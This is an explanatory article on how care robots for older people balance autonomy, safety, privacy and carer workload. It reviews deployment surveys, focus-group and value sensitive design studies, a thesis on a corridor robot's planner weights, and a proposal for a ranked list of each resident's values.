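# Value trade-offs in care robots for older people: balancing autonomy, safety and carer workload while the robot is running

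## What care robots do for older people, and where their aims conflict

A care robot is a machine that does, or helps with, one or more of a human carer's tasks. It may help a nurse lift a resident out of bed, steady somebody on the way to the toilet, bring lunch, or raise an alarm after a fall. "Carer" here means anyone who looks after an older person, paid or unpaid, including nursing home staff and a daughter-in-law who does the laundry. The usual reason for buying care robots is a shortage of carers.

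In the 31 OECD countries with data, most of them rich, there were 5 paid care workers per 100 people aged 65 and over in 2023, the same as in 2013. Norway had 13.0 and Greece 0.2. A flat ratio is a problem because the population over 65 is getting older. People aged 80 and over make up 4.6% of the population in OECD countries, a share projected to reach 9.8% by 2050 (Colombo and Suzuki, 2023). Low pay, physical strain and insecure contracts make care jobs hard to fill. Families provide much of the remaining care. According to the OECD, about one in eight people aged 50 and over across 25 countries provides informal care.

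Japan had about 2.15 million care workers in 2022 and will need about 2.72 million in 2040, according to 厚生労働省's *介護テクノロジーに係る施策の動向について* (2026), a health ministry briefing. The government wants technology to make up part of the difference and aims to save 20% of working time by 2040. 溝川's *2025年度 特別養護老人ホームの人材確保に関する調査について* (2026) found that 64.0% of the nursing homes surveyed in late 2025 were already short of staff, by 5.5 people on average. China, the source of several examples below, had 323.38 million people aged 60 and over at the end of 2025, or 23% of its population, according to official figures reported in 人民網日本語版's *高齢者介護の現場に進出する「サイバー介護士」* (2026).

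### The kinds of robot, and which of them are in use

In care work, transfer means moving a person between bed, chair, bath and toilet. The Japanese ministry's official list of care technology includes two kinds of device for this. One is a powered frame that the carer wears, which adds force to the carer's lift. The other is a separate machine that takes part of the load. Both kinds are on the market, but humanoid robots that would do the lifting themselves, such as Japan's AIREC, are still prototypes.

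Mobility devices help older people move. A powered indoor walker, for instance, helps them stand up, sit down and get to the toilet, and an outdoor version also carries shopping. Other devices are worn on the body and help prevent falls.

Some German care homes now have permanent social robots that chat with residents and remind them to take their medicines, as Euronews' *Emma und Willi* (2026) reported in June. *Wie Roboter den Alltag älterer Menschen verändern* (Chen, 2026) describes an exercise class in Wuzhen, in eastern China, where a small robot called Xiaobai guides residents by making movements for them to follow. The same article describes a service robot that fetches a resident's meal.

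Monitoring devices are mostly networked sensors, which let staff check on residents at night without walking a fixed round. It is debatable whether a sensor is a robot. The Japanese ministry supports sensors, walkers and transfer aids under one programme, but some researchers count none of them as robots.

Companion robots are the care robots most people picture, and the best known is PARO, a robotic seal that responds to touch. *How large is China's companion robot market?* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026) describes a scene at a nursing home in Shenzhen where robots recite poetry, lead tai chi and play Chinese chess. One of the robots had arrived only that morning, so the article is better evidence of commercial interest than of established use.

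The best source on established use is a Japanese survey from autumn 2025, 厚生労働省's *介護現場における生産性の向上等を通じた働きやすい職場環境づくりに資する調査研究事業* (2026). It received 6,875 replies from care services, a response rate of 35.1%. The middle column below covers only residential and overnight services, while the right-hand column covers services of every type that had acquired the device.

| Device | Residential services that have it | Acquirers that no longer use it |
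|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 47.2% | 1.8% |
| Bathing | 26.2% | 2.7% |
| Transfer | 15.8% | 18.7% |
| Mobility | 4.4% | 11.8% |
| Communication | 2.9% | 18.8% |
| Toileting | 2.2% | 12.8% |

Monitoring is routine in Japan (the figure was 30.0% three years earlier), and bathing equipment is common. A minority of homes regularly use transfer devices, and nearly a fifth of the services that acquired one have stopped using it. Mobility and communication devices are on sale but rare. The ministry has no category for fetching robots, and the evidence for them comes from individual homes like the one in Wuzhen. General-purpose machines are at an earlier stage. Workerbot9, a German robot, is already in series production, and its developers plan to adapt it to support nursing staff and entertain patients (Müller, *So soll dieser Roboter künftig Pflegekräfte entlasten und Patienten unterhalten*). They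 have hospitals in mind rather than care homes.

Research has concentrated on social and companion robots, which are not the devices that homes buy most often. *Robots in Assisted Living Facilities* (Trainum, Tunis and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 69 studies of robots in residential care, leaving out walkers and transfer aids. Sixty of the studies concerned social or companion robots, and 22 concerned PARO. Only six looked at robots that help staff with their work.

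### What the values mean

In this field, a value is something a person or group considers important. The clearest set of definitions comes from ACCOMPANY, a European research project that ran from 2011 to 2014 and used an existing robot, the Care-O-bot, as a companion for older people living alone. *A tentative proposal for an ethical framework* (Draper and Sorell, 2014) defines autonomy as "being able to set goals in life and choose means". Independence is being able to carry out those goals without other people's permission, help or resources. Safety is "being able readily to avoid pain or harm", and privacy is being able to pursue one's goals and act on one's choices unobserved. The framework's other two values are enablement, which is having the means to realise one's choices, and social connectedness.

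Dignity is not among the six, though it ranks high in public policy. Japan's care insurance law names it as an aim alongside independent living (櫻井, 2023, *介護保険制度の見直しに向けた議論（3）*). As a working definition, dignity means being treated as an adult whose body and wishes deserve respect, including while someone else washes, lifts or undresses that person. Coaxing can violate dignity, as in Draper and Sorell's example of a person who dislikes walking in the rain. Offering to get wet with them treats their reason for not walking as childish stubbornness.

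Carer workload is the time, physical strain and attention involved in providing care. It includes work that the robot creates, such as charging it, fetching it from a cupboard and answering its false alarms.

Autonomy and independence are easy to confuse, as an invented case from the ACCOMPANY project shows. Marie is 78 and has leg ulcers that will heal faster if she moves about. Her nurse suggests that she walk to the kitchen with the robot and let it carry the drink back. Marie is afraid of falling and finds walking uncomfortable, so she sends the robot alone. This supports her autonomy, since she chose both the drink and how to get it. But it may reduce her independence, because a person who stops fetching things can lose the ability to fetch them.

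The other distinction is between saving a carer's time and improving care. In the Wuzhen home, bathing a bedridden resident used to take two carers, and with a mobile shower system it takes one. The manager told Chen that staff can spend the time saved talking with residents, but the shower system doesn't ensure that they do. A home could equally use the time to run with fewer staff. Japanese rules allow certain homes that use several technologies to employ 0.9 carers for every three residents instead of one, provided that their data show no loss of quality and a lighter load on staff.

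The Japanese survey suggests the same gap. Among services with transfer devices, 83.9% reported less strain on staff and 33.2% reported better care, which the ministry describes with examples such as support for independence and more chances for social contact. Part of the difference comes from what the buyers wanted. Asked about their aims at purchase, 94.1% said they had hoped to relieve staff, while only 46.0% had hoped to improve care. The reported effects are also managers' impressions rather than measurements.

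### Three recurring conflicts

The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) sums up the demand for these machines as fall prevention for older people and help with mobility for carers. Conflict arises over what an older person should give up to avoid falling, even though the two sides hardly seem to disagree about the aims themselves.

**Autonomy against safety.** Louis, another of the ACCOMPANY cases, is 75, lives alone and falls about once a week. He can usually get up with the robot's help, and he refuses to let it alert his family. After one fall he lay on the floor for several hours and developed a bladder infection. His daughters-in-law took turns sitting with him until he recovered, and they now want the robot to call them every time he falls.

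Draper and Sorell treat autonomy as the overriding value for people who can make their own decisions. They think older adults have the same right as anyone else to choose badly. But they rank safety from serious harm nearly as high, because an injury that left Louis dependent would also reduce his autonomy. His relatives have a claim too, since they bear part of the burden. To test a restriction, Draper and Sorell ask whether one could justify it to a middle-aged adult. This test is a good argument against the family's other demand, to block Louis's online poker. It is less useful for deciding what to do about his falls, because a 45-year-old who fell regularly would also come under pressure to accept an alarm. Most people in the project's focus groups favoured a compromise in which Louis could delay the alert but not cancel it.

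**Privacy versus monitoring.** A robot can remind someone to take a pill at a set time, which requires no information about the person beyond the schedule. Or it can monitor whether they have taken the pill and remind them only when the dose is late. The second approach may do more for people's independence because it gives them a chance to remember for themselves, and it avoids prompting them to take a second dose. But the robot has to observe them and record what they do, and a natural next step is to use that record to alert a doctor or relative when missed doses become dangerous.

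Draper and Sorell argue that the harm to privacy depends mainly on who can access a robot's recordings. A machine has no prurient interest in what it records, and a gossiping carer may well be more intrusive. But a log is harder to dispute than a carer's memory. If a patient tells the nurse that she has been moving about more, as Marie does, a robot's record could show that this is untrue. Draper and Sorell conclude that health staff should not use the record to check a patient's story without the patient's consent. Monitoring may sometimes protect privacy too. In Japan, 40.4% of services with monitoring devices had replaced fixed night rounds with visits according to need, which presumably means that staff enter bedrooms less often.

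**Supporting independence can slow care down.** Many older people can wash, dress or walk to the toilet if they have enough time, but a carer with other people waiting finishes sooner by taking over. The choice of machine can affect this trade-off, since a transfer device moves the person to the toilet, while a powered walker helps them stand and walk there. The same trade-off arises in software when a robot is programmed to offer to go with someone to get a drink instead of fetching it for them.

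Draper and Sorell defend that refusal if the person agreed to it beforehand. They argue that an older person who accepted a robot in order to stay active has made an autonomous choice, and that this choice outweighs immediate convenience, partly because relatives and taxpayers have to meet the needs that lost abilities create. The weak point in this argument is that pain can change. Walking may hurt Marie more on Tuesday than it did on Monday, and a robot that holds her to Monday's agreement may not detect the difference.

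### Design time and run time

Design time is when people build and configure a robot, and run time is when it is in use with the people it serves. If a designer sets the fall alert at ten minutes, that setting applies both to Louis, who wants to be left alone, and to a neighbour with brittle bones who is terrified of lying on the floor. Any single figure will be wrong for somebody. Draper and Sorell add that older people, relatives and professional carers often disagree already, and that it is hard to see how a designer could resolve their disputes in advance without taking sides.

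An infection, a bereavement or a bad night can also change what a person can do and what they want, so a setting that suited Louis in spring may be dangerous by autumn.

Adjusting at run time means changing how the robot weighs its aims once it is in the home, without rebuilding it. Someone might lengthen the alert delay, choose a different person to call, or switch off monitoring for an hour. Designers still set the limits, such as the longest permitted delay. Draper and Sorell suggest letting people interrupt monitoring for short, clearly defined periods, but note that an abusive carer could hide poor care by pressuring the older person to switch monitoring off.

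To adjust a trade-off, the robot needs to represent it explicitly, and researchers have developed five ways to do this. With a value priority list, the robot follows one person's ranking, so if Louis falls and has put autonomy above safety, it holds back from calling his family. With scored duties, designers score each possible action by how far it serves or breaks duties such as preventing harm, and the robot picks the action with the best balance. A rule with exceptions sets a default and the cases that cancel it, such as calling Louis's family when he falls unless he answers and is getting up. With weighted harms, the robot estimates how likely it is that he is hurt and compares the harm of a needless call with that of a late one. Limits on movement build the trade-off into physical help. For example, a powered walker lets Louis steer where he likes but brakes at the top of the stairs.

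## How designers find out what people value and turn it into robot settings

Someone has to supply the ranking, rule or number that a robot uses to make a trade-off. Designers who don't ask the people who will live with the robot rely on their own assumptions or on settings an earlier programmer left in the code. The best-known method for avoiding this is value sensitive design, in which a team studies the values of everyone a technology affects and builds the technology to respect those values.

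### Value sensitive design and its care-centred version

The method combines three kinds of work, and teams go back and forth between them. In conceptual work, they establish whom the technology affects and what the values at stake mean. In empirical work, they question and observe those people. In technical work, they examine how particular features help or harm the values. In a care home, the people affected include residents and staff, who deal with the robot directly, and people who never meet it, such as a resident's daughter whose divorce the robot might mention in a corridor.

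Value sensitive design doesn't prescribe any values, so a team could follow it and build a robot around speed and cost if that was what its interviewees talked about. In 2013 the ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe proposed a care-centred version that does prescribe values. It draws them from care ethics, a school of moral philosophy that treats care as a relationship rather than a series of tasks. Three of the four values come from the political theorist Joan Tronto: attentiveness (noticing that someone needs something), responsibility (taking it on) and competence (doing it well). The fourth is reciprocity, the part that the person receiving care plays in the exchange. On this view, an activity counts as care only if it meets a need rather than a want and involves some reciprocity.

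*From Moral Will to Moral Skill* (Landuyt, 2026), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, lays out van Wynsberghe's method in six steps. The method could be applied, for example, to the job of walking a resident to physiotherapy.

1. Describe the practice before there is any robot. Who fetches the resident, how fast do they walk, what do they talk about, and who else uses the corridor?
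2. Identify the values in the practice and who is responsible for what. A carer who chats on the way may learn that the resident slept badly, and a task list with the entry "transport to therapy" would miss that.
3. Describe the robot's abilities and appearance. Here designers can choose abilities that serve the values from step 2, such as matching the resident's pace.
4. Analyse the practice again with the robot in it.
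5. Compare the two versions. The robot may get everyone to therapy on time while nobody hears about the bad night.
6. Recommend changes to the robot or to the home's own rules, for instance that the therapist should ask how the resident slept.

For years this method remained mostly theory. Vetter, Dobrosovestnova and colleagues (2024), in *From care practices to speculative vignettes*, knew of no empirical study that had followed it, so they tried it with a non-profit care provider in Austria. They shadowed seven care workers for four to eight hours each, then interviewed six care workers and ran three card workshops, each with one resident and one care worker. Ten people took part in the interviews and workshops, as two care workers did both.

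Vetter and colleagues asked people what good care meant to them, rather than starting from van Wynsberghe's four values. They drew five themes from the answers: trust that grows through time and routine, negotiation among everyone involved, emotional give and take, the part that objects and rooms play in care, and care workers' care for themselves. The last theme is missing from both van Wynsberghe's list and the six values of the ACCOMPANY project, so starting from either list would have left it out. It matters for workload because a slow walk down the corridor with a resident may also be a carer's only rest from lifting, and a robot that takes over the walk also removes that rest. The study involved ten people at one provider, only three of them residents, so it can't show how widely care workers share this concern.

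The team turned its themes into six short fictional scenes with imaginary robots to show the tensions a robot would create. Scenes like these give designers questions to think about, but designers still need to do much more work to get from those questions to robot settings.

### What 123 people made of four imagined cases

The largest of these studies tested an existing list of values. The ACCOMPANY ethicists had argued on philosophical grounds for putting autonomy first, and they wanted to know whether older people and carers who had not seen the argument would agree. *Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2016) reports on 21 focus groups with 123 participants in France, the Netherlands and the UK. Older people, unpaid carers and paid carers met in separate groups, and all discussed the same four cases.

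Two of these were Marie, who won't walk to the kitchen, and Louis, who won't let the robot report his falls. The third, Frank, is 89 and uses the robot's screen about once a month to talk about fishing with a childhood friend. His daughter worries that the friend will die, and she wants the robot to steer Frank towards an online fishing forum. Frank says he is too old to make new friends. Nina, who is 70, has been so irritable since her stroke that two cleaners have refused to work for her. Her robot does not help her until she says please.

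All three kinds of group tried to reach agreement before deciding whose wishes should come first, but in different ways. Older people proposed compromises, such as letting Frank try the forum and dropping the idea if he disliked it. When no compromise was possible, they tended to think the older person's wishes should prevail. Unpaid carers relied on persuasion and accepted that they might have to give in if it failed. Paid carers spoke of negotiating, and conceded less. One would have told Louis that the fall alert was the bare minimum and that they could no longer support him at home without it. Paid carers also pointed out that they had limited time and had to share it fairly among clients.

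Participants put autonomy ahead of most other values. They generally disliked the idea of a robot correcting Nina's manners, which they saw as an attempt to change what she was like. Some found it frightening that a machine might refuse to help her. They welcomed reminders to take prescribed medicine but were much more doubtful about a robot that tried to stop someone smoking or drinking.

Falls were the exception, because the predominant feeling in every group was that the robot should call for help after a fall whatever the older person wanted. This feeling was behind the compromise that let Louis delay his alert but not cancel it. He could also decide whom the robot called, but he had to choose someone. One paid carer suggested sending the alarm once he had been in the same spot for ten minutes. Others spoke vaguely of the point at which he would come to harm. The groups never agreed on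 a time, so a designer would still have had to make up a number for the timer.

Some of these results are more trustworthy than others. Draper and Sorell wrote the cases to set their own six values against one another, then searched the transcripts for those six. They acknowledge that this almost certainly biased the results, so finding no new values isn't very informative. The result on falls is stronger because it went against their expectations, leading them to conclude that safety may matter more than they had thought.

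The participants also filled gaps in the stories. Some settled a case by supposing that the older person had agreed to the robot's rules before it arrived, though this was not in any of the four stories. Others pictured the robot standing in front of Marie's television until she put her leg up. The participants were therefore judging different robots, and their opinion of a robot that pesters people depended on how much pestering they imagined. Imagined cases are good for bringing out the reasons people find relevant, but they are poor evidence of what people would put up with after living with a robot for a month.

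### One robot with one job

Participants have less to imagine when a study asks about a specific task. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, studied a planned robot that would escort care home residents to therapy. It would receive the assignment, find the resident, remind them of the appointment, guide them to the therapy room, keep them company on the way and hand them over. The 23 participants were five residents, eight care staff, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders.

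Interviewees first said in their own words what mattered to them at each stage, with and without a robot. They then received 14 cards, each with a value and its definition, and picked the three most important for each task. There were also two focus groups, and in one, residents watched a real robot demonstrate different behaviours. Eight of the 22 values in the final list were not on the cards and came from the participants, including collaboration, efficiency and individuality (meeting each person's own needs and preferences).

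Some of the residents' answers are specific enough to program. Residents wanted the robot to overtake them on their left, adjust its speed and give a signal. One resident was happy for the robot to knock and then come in, while another wanted it to ask permission. A separate setting for each door would satisfy both residents, whereas a compromise between their wishes would not.

Participants mentioned competence most often, followed by individuality, trust and safety. Autonomy ranked much lower. Yet when asked about a resident who refuses to go to therapy, every group agreed that the resident decides. Everyone except the residents thought the robot should first try to motivate the person, and one therapist said that staff always try at least twice. If a designer had used the number of mentions as weights, the robot would have overruled residents who refused, which no group wanted. How often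 people mention a value seems to depend on how often the task brings it to mind, so counting mentions reveals little about what they would give up for that value.

The groups disagreed about the way back. Some residents wanted to return to their rooms alone. One didn't like the idea of telling the robot where to go, and another didn't want to burden it too much. A care staff member objected that "in this case, safety comes first", because some residents can't judge the danger and may have an accident, and staff can't find them afterwards.

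Zhong and Schmiedel take neither side and ask designers to look for solutions that keep residents safe while preserving their sense of independence. This is hard. A robot could follow at a distance, for example, but it would then be watching someone who had asked to be left alone, and the researchers count being unable to insist on returning alone as a loss of privacy. The care worker's objection concerned only some residents and depended on the situation, so the two sides may well agree about most individual people. The robot needs information about which resident it is with and how that person is today, and someone has to decide who has the authority to make that assessment.

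The same article describes an earlier study in which Kim and colleagues put two dilemmas to medical staff and carers. Both groups reached similar decisions about the first, in which an older person keeps refusing medicine despite the robot's reminders. They disagreed about the second, in which a robot uses a camera to watch for falls in the bathroom and the older person wants privacy. Medical staff worried about how filming would affect the person's dignity and wanted the robot to stop at once when asked. Carers thought they needed the observation to do their job, even if it meant some loss of dignity and autonomy.

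Kim and colleagues responded by changing the software so that, as Zhong and Schmiedel describe it, the robot works out the position of a person's joints from the camera images and uses those movements instead of storing the pictures. This is a good example of value sensitive design because it makes the trade-off smaller before anyone has to decide it. The joint positions show when someone has fallen, so a carer can respond without seeing a picture of a naked person. But the bathroom still has a camera, so the change satisfies people who object to a permanent record but not those who asked the robot to stop looking.

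In these studies, the firmest demands for safety tended to come from people who would have to deal with the consequences: the paid carers who insisted on Louis's alarm, the care worker who would have to search for a missing resident, and the carers who wanted to see into the bathroom. They may be right, but the settings will partly depend on whom a design team invites. Zhong and Schmiedel interviewed thirteen staff and therapists and five residents, so the staff would have won a simple vote. Samples of this size can show that people disagree and about what, but not how many residents want to walk back alone.

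### From a value to a number in the code

Unlike the studies described so far, Landuyt's work produced a working program whose numbers can be inspected. Landuyt did it as an intern at Heemskerk Innovative Technology, a Dutch robotics firm that is expanding into health care. The robot was a TIAGo, a wheeled machine with arms, and its job was to carry supplies and waste along corridors without getting in people's way.

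The thesis includes 19 interviews with engineers and carers, four of them with the firm's own engineers. For the carers, Landuyt mainly sat in on interviews that project partners conducted, and put extra questions to nurses and therapists while the robot was on site. Engineers and carers used the same words for different things. To the nurses, attentiveness meant reading a patient's body, whereas one engineer described it as a sensor that raises an alarm when the patient leaves the bed. On reciprocity, a nurse talked about preferring care "with the coffee included", while an engineer called such things nice to have but secondary. Another engineer said they tend to drop out of development because it is much easier to measure how many kilograms a robot can lift than how a patient experiences it.

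Landuyt used a value hierarchy, a tool from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel. It breaks a value down into norms for a particular situation, then breaks those norms down into requirements that an engineer can check.

| Value | Norm in the corridor | Technical requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | People can see where the robot is about to go | Movements that signal intention, such as turning before setting off |
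| Attentiveness | People count for more than objects | Costs that vary with the distance to a person |
| Justice | The burden of making way is shared fairly, with no one rule for every place | Settings that can change between hospital and care home |

Each step down the hierarchy is a judgement and can lose part of the original value's meaning. Responsiveness began as a patient's feeling that somebody had reacted to their need. By the last column it has become a requirement that the robot turn before it drives. A robot could meet that requirement and still drive past a resident who was calling for help.

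Still, the requirement changed how the robot moved. The TIAGo's base can slide sideways, which is efficient but gives people no clue about where it is going. Landuyt blocked the sideways movement, so the robot has to turn first, and limited its speed to 0.4 metres per second. Attentiveness posed a more basic problem, because the robot's laser scanner could not detect the animated people shown on screen in the simulator. Landuyt had to write a program that passed on their positions.

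The requirement also determined the choice of planner, the software that decides the robot's path. Every 0.05 seconds it generates 250 possible paths, looks three seconds ahead along each one and gives each a total cost. The robot follows the paths that score low. In the code, the total is:

total cost = 2 × goal cost + 5 × fixed-obstacle cost + moving-obstacle cost + social cost

The social cost discourages the robot from switching sides as it passes a person. At each point on a path, the planner combines the positions and velocities of the robot and the person into a number called the momentum, whose sign shows the side on which they are passing. If the sign stays the same from one moment to the next, the planner lowers the cost by 11 times the size of the momentum (5.5 for a momentum of 0.5). If the sign flips, it raises the cost by 10. The robot therefore picks a side early and keeps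 to it, which makes its intention easy to read.

The ratio of two weights measures a robot's priorities only if the quantities they multiply have similar ranges. Landuyt concludes from the weights of 11 on momentum and 2 on goal cost that the robot gives politeness 5.5 times as much priority as efficiency, but the thesis doesn't show that momentum and goal cost do have similar ranges. A carer couldn't tell from the two weights how long the robot would wait to let someone pass.

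More importantly, Landuyt found that the numbers came from code the project had inherited, not from the interviews or the value hierarchy. They were constants that nobody could change without editing the program. The work with nurses and engineers had determined what kind of planner to use, but an earlier programmer's choice of −11 determined how strongly it would act. Landuyt's engineers similarly complained that van Wynsberghe's method offers little guidance on the many small choices between describing the robot and evaluating it.

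### The same behaviour in different places

Landuyt compared the social planner with Nav2, the standard navigation software for robots of this type. One measure was jerk, which is how abruptly acceleration changes. In simulated runs through two everyday corridor scenes, median jerk was about 12 to 14 metres per second cubed for Nav2 and about 3 to 4 for the social planner, with 5 as the limit for comfort. But in a narrow passage the social planner took a longer route, about 1.5 times the straight-line distance compared with 1.2 for Nav2. It also often came within 45 centimetres of people and did not always stay farther from them than Nav2 did.

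Then 20 people, most of them care workers, managers, support staff and engineers, judged the two planners from videos of three scenes: a busy corridor, a narrow passage and an emergency with a nurse in a hurry. According to Landuyt, their judgments depended on the institution. Hospital staff liked the standard planner because it was predictable and kept to its lane, and often described the other planner's swerving as erratic. People in care homes saw the same swerving as attention to residents who might not be able to step aside, and saw the standard planner's stopping and waiting as a failure to respond.

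The individual choices only weakly support this. The thesis lists these choices for 16 of the 20 people, and the table below shows how many preferred the social planner.

| Where they were from | Busy corridor | Narrow passage | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care homes (7 people) | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Hospitals (6 people) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Clinics and disability care (3 people) | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Most people from care homes chose the standard planner in both everyday scenes, as did most of the hospital group. In the busy corridor, three of the seven people from care homes chose the social planner, compared with one of the six in the hospital group. That difference could easily be chance. People in different institutions may have given different reasons, but these numbers don't show that care homes prefer the social planner.

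Participants' choices did differ greatly between situations. Fourteen of the 16 wanted the social planner in the emergency, and only one person chose the same planner in all three scenes. Landuyt sees a gap between what people say and what they choose, because the early interviews often raised justice and patient autonomy, but in the emergency people wanted whatever cleared the corridor fastest. That is a good reason to be cautious about interviews, though watching a video also differs from standing in the corridor. The simulated pedestrians followed fixed paths and never reacted to the robot. The comparison was also uneven, because the standard planner had a map of the building and the social planner handled walls poorly.

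Landuyt proposes separate settings for hospitals and care homes. In a hospital, the robot should keep to its path and average more than 0.8 metres per second, twice the top speed of the social planner in the tests. In a care home, it should slow down and yield. The thesis is inconsistent about how much room the robot should leave around people. One passage gives the wider margin to care homes, and another gives it to hospitals. The settings are preliminary and would need testing before use.

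The choices in the table suggest that even a good pair of settings would not be enough. An installer can set a robot to "care home" once, but an emergency starts and ends within minutes, in the same corridor and with the same staff. If people want the robot to behave one way before a nurse comes running and another way while she passes, it has to change its behaviour while it is in use.

This supports behaviour that adapts, but it doesn't settle who should control it. A designer could program the switch in advance, so that the robot clears the way whenever someone runs. The case for letting people in the home adjust the robot themselves rests more on disagreements between individuals, such as the two residents with different rules for their doors, or those who want to walk back from therapy alone. Sensors can't detect a preference like that in someone new to the robot. The case is also consistent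 with the argument by the researchers Poulsen and Burmeister that designers should not make all the trade-offs. Landuyt suggests giving care staff a slider that runs from urgency to comfort and changes the planner's weights as the robot drives. Staff could then change weights such as the −11, but residents, who are also affected, could not.

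## A ranked list of each person's values

Landuyt's slider would let care staff change a robot's priorities while it drives. Poulsen and Burmeister (2019), in *Overcoming carer shortages with care robots*, had already made the more ambitious proposal that the robot base its choices on the priorities of the person it looks after. In their design, the attentive framework, the robot keeps a ranked list of each person's values and consults it whenever there is more than one way to do a job. They call such a robot an Attento.

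### Why leave the choice until run time

The proposal rests on a claim from care ethics that good care is "determinative in practice", meaning that carers can only work out what it requires while they are giving it. A nurse who accepts a duty to help others still has to judge when to help, how, how much and whom. Poulsen and Burmeister conclude that a robot doing a carer's job must make the same judgements while giving care. They criticise care-centred value sensitive design, which also starts from care ethics, for leaving the trade-offs to designers and giving robots no method for making them after the design stage.

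Bathing is an example of the problem. Poulsen, Burmeister and Tien (2018), in *A New Design Approach and Framework for Elderly Care Robots*, imagine designers who program a robot to close the curtain around the bath to protect dignity. Some people would be grateful. Others would object because they dislike enclosed spaces, feel threatened behind a curtain with a machine they don't trust, fear that no carer would see them drowning, or were talking to their partner in the doorway.

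This is a strong reason not to decide at design time how the robot handles the curtain, but a weaker reason to let the robot decide, because a human carer would notice the partner in the doorway and the robot might not.

### Which values are fixed and which are ranked

Poulsen and Burmeister distinguish intrinsic values, which designers build in permanently, from extrinsic values, which the robot ranks. Intrinsic values are the goals of care, such as safety, emergency help, freedom, human rights, quality of life, trust, wellbeing and comfort. Extrinsic values describe how a person wants the robot to treat them while it pursues those goals. When a robot baths someone, for instance, hygiene is intrinsic and quietness is extrinsic. Designers also keep control of technical matters such as how fast a robotic arm moves.

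According to Poulsen, Burmeister and Tien, the robot may never decide that one intrinsic value matters more than another, and it may never put an extrinsic value above an intrinsic one.

The extrinsic values go into the value priority list. Poulsen and Burmeister give this example for an imaginary resident:

| Level | What the resident places there |
|---|---|
| 1 (top) | Social connectedness |
| 2 | Autonomy and independence |
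| 3 | Respect |
| 4 | Privacy and consent |
| 5 (bottom) | Dignity |

Consent is an odd value to rank, because giving a robot standing permission to come in is itself a form of consent. A person who does so may still care about being asked in general.

The robot works out the ranking from what it observes and then checks it in four ways. It asks the person or their guardian, notes anything they volunteer about the person's values, consults other carers, and reviews what it has already learned about the person. Each check can reorder the list. Poulsen and Burmeister don't explain which source should prevail when, for example, a resident and her guardian give different answers.

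Observation can mislead too. A resident whose carers have walked in unannounced for years may have stopped objecting, and a robot could take her silence to mean she doesn't mind. Asking her would correct the mistake, but a computer scientist who reviewed the design for Poulsen and Burmeister warned that a robot constantly confirming people's values could become "insufferable". A computer ethicist thought the robot might reorder the list too readily.

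### One bedroom door, three rankings

Poulsen and Burmeister illustrate the list with a robot that delivers medicine in a nursing home. A resident has woken up late for her medicine and is getting out of bed, partly dressed. The robot outside her door assumes she is awake but has no information about whether she is dressed. Poulsen and Burmeister keep the goal, her wellbeing, fixed and vary the value at the top of her list.

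| Ranked first | Options in the scenario | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Knock, or let itself in | Knocks |
| Independence | Knock, or call a human carer | Knocks |
| Social connectedness | Knock, let itself in, or ask a carer or another resident to go in | Lets itself in and reminds her to take her medicine |

In the third case, the resident enjoys unexpected visits and ranks privacy and dignity near the bottom of her list, which was shown earlier. The robot therefore walks in on her while she is half dressed, and Poulsen and Burmeister consider this acceptable to her.

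The first two rankings lead to the same action, so a robot that always knocked would satisfy both residents without a list. The list matters only for the third resident, and staff could have found out what she wanted by asking her whether the robot may come in without waiting for her to answer. The residents in Zhong and Schmiedel's study answered much the same question without ranking any values.

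A value list could still be useful in situations that the person was never asked about. If the robot has learned that someone cares about privacy, it can apply that value at the bathroom door, during a video call and when a visitor arrives. This works only if the person means the same thing by privacy in all three situations. Poulsen and Burmeister recognise that people interpret values differently and require the robot to respect each person's interpretation, but a list of single words doesn't record that interpretation.

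### How a strict ranking chooses

Poulsen and Burmeister say that the robot considers the highest-priority values first each time it selects an action, but they don't give a formula. The simplest reading is what mathematicians call a lexicographic order, after the way dictionaries sort words. To compare two actions, the robot finds the highest-ranked value on which they differ and takes the action that does better on it. Nothing lower on the list matters. If s₁(A) is how well action A serves the top value, s₂(A) how well it serves the second, and so on, the robot prefers A to B when:

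s₁(A) > s₁(B), or s₁(A) = s₁(B) and s₂(A) > s₂(B), and so on down the list.

A ranked list is attractive because nobody has to put a number on dignity, and a resident or her daughter could read the list and object to it.

At the door, if the resident ranks privacy first, the method clearly favours knocking, which protects her privacy better than walking in. If she ranks independence first, knocking is better than calling a carer, because she can manage without one. But knocking and walking in look about equally good for her independence, so the choice between them depends on her second-ranked value, which the scenario doesn't specify. If it were social connectedness, the robot would presumably walk in. The example list also puts independence and autonomy in the same category, and the framework has no rule for choosing between them.

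A more serious weakness is that a ranking doesn't show how much of one value a person would give up for another. Suppose a woman ranks privacy first and social connectedness second, and her granddaughter wants to make a video call. The call requires the robot's camera, which slightly reduces the woman's privacy. A robot that followed the ranking strictly would refuse every call, though she might accept the camera for an hour with her granddaughter and object to it only when she was getting dressed.

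Poulsen and Burmeister themselves depart from strict ranking. They consider what would happen if the sociable resident also valued privacy or dignity highly, though still less than company. They suggest the robot would most likely ask a carer or another resident to go in, or else just knock. Sending someone in still gives her the company she wants. Knocking gives up the surprise visit, which serves her top value, for the sake of something she ranks lower. That trade-off seems sensible, but the robot couldn't make it using only the order of the list.

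Rankings also leave out uncertainty. The robot at the door can't tell whether the resident is dressed. If social connectedness ranks first, it goes in whether the chance that she is undressed is one in a hundred or nine in ten, while if privacy ranks first, the slightest chance of intruding keeps it out. Numerical weights can represent both how much a value matters and how likely a harm is, but someone has to find the numbers.

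### Four experts and fifty completed surveys

In 2017 Poulsen and Burmeister tested their proposal using descriptions of the medicine robot, which did not exist. They first consulted four experts: the computer scientist, the computer ethicist, a registered nurse and a robotics academic. Three of the four agreed that the design was sensitive to people's values and would deliver good, individual care. The ethicist doubted whether anyone could build it and judged the AI of the time "definitely not up to scratch", though chatbots have since become able to hold a long conversation with someone about their preferences.

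The experts most sharply criticised the robot's use of persuasion. In the original design, the robot could bring the medicine to a reluctant person's mouth. The nurse said that professional standards ruled out threats, intimidation, misdirection and lying. The robotics academic pointed out that a carer might already have given the person the medicine without the robot detecting it, so pressing them to take it could lead to a double dose.

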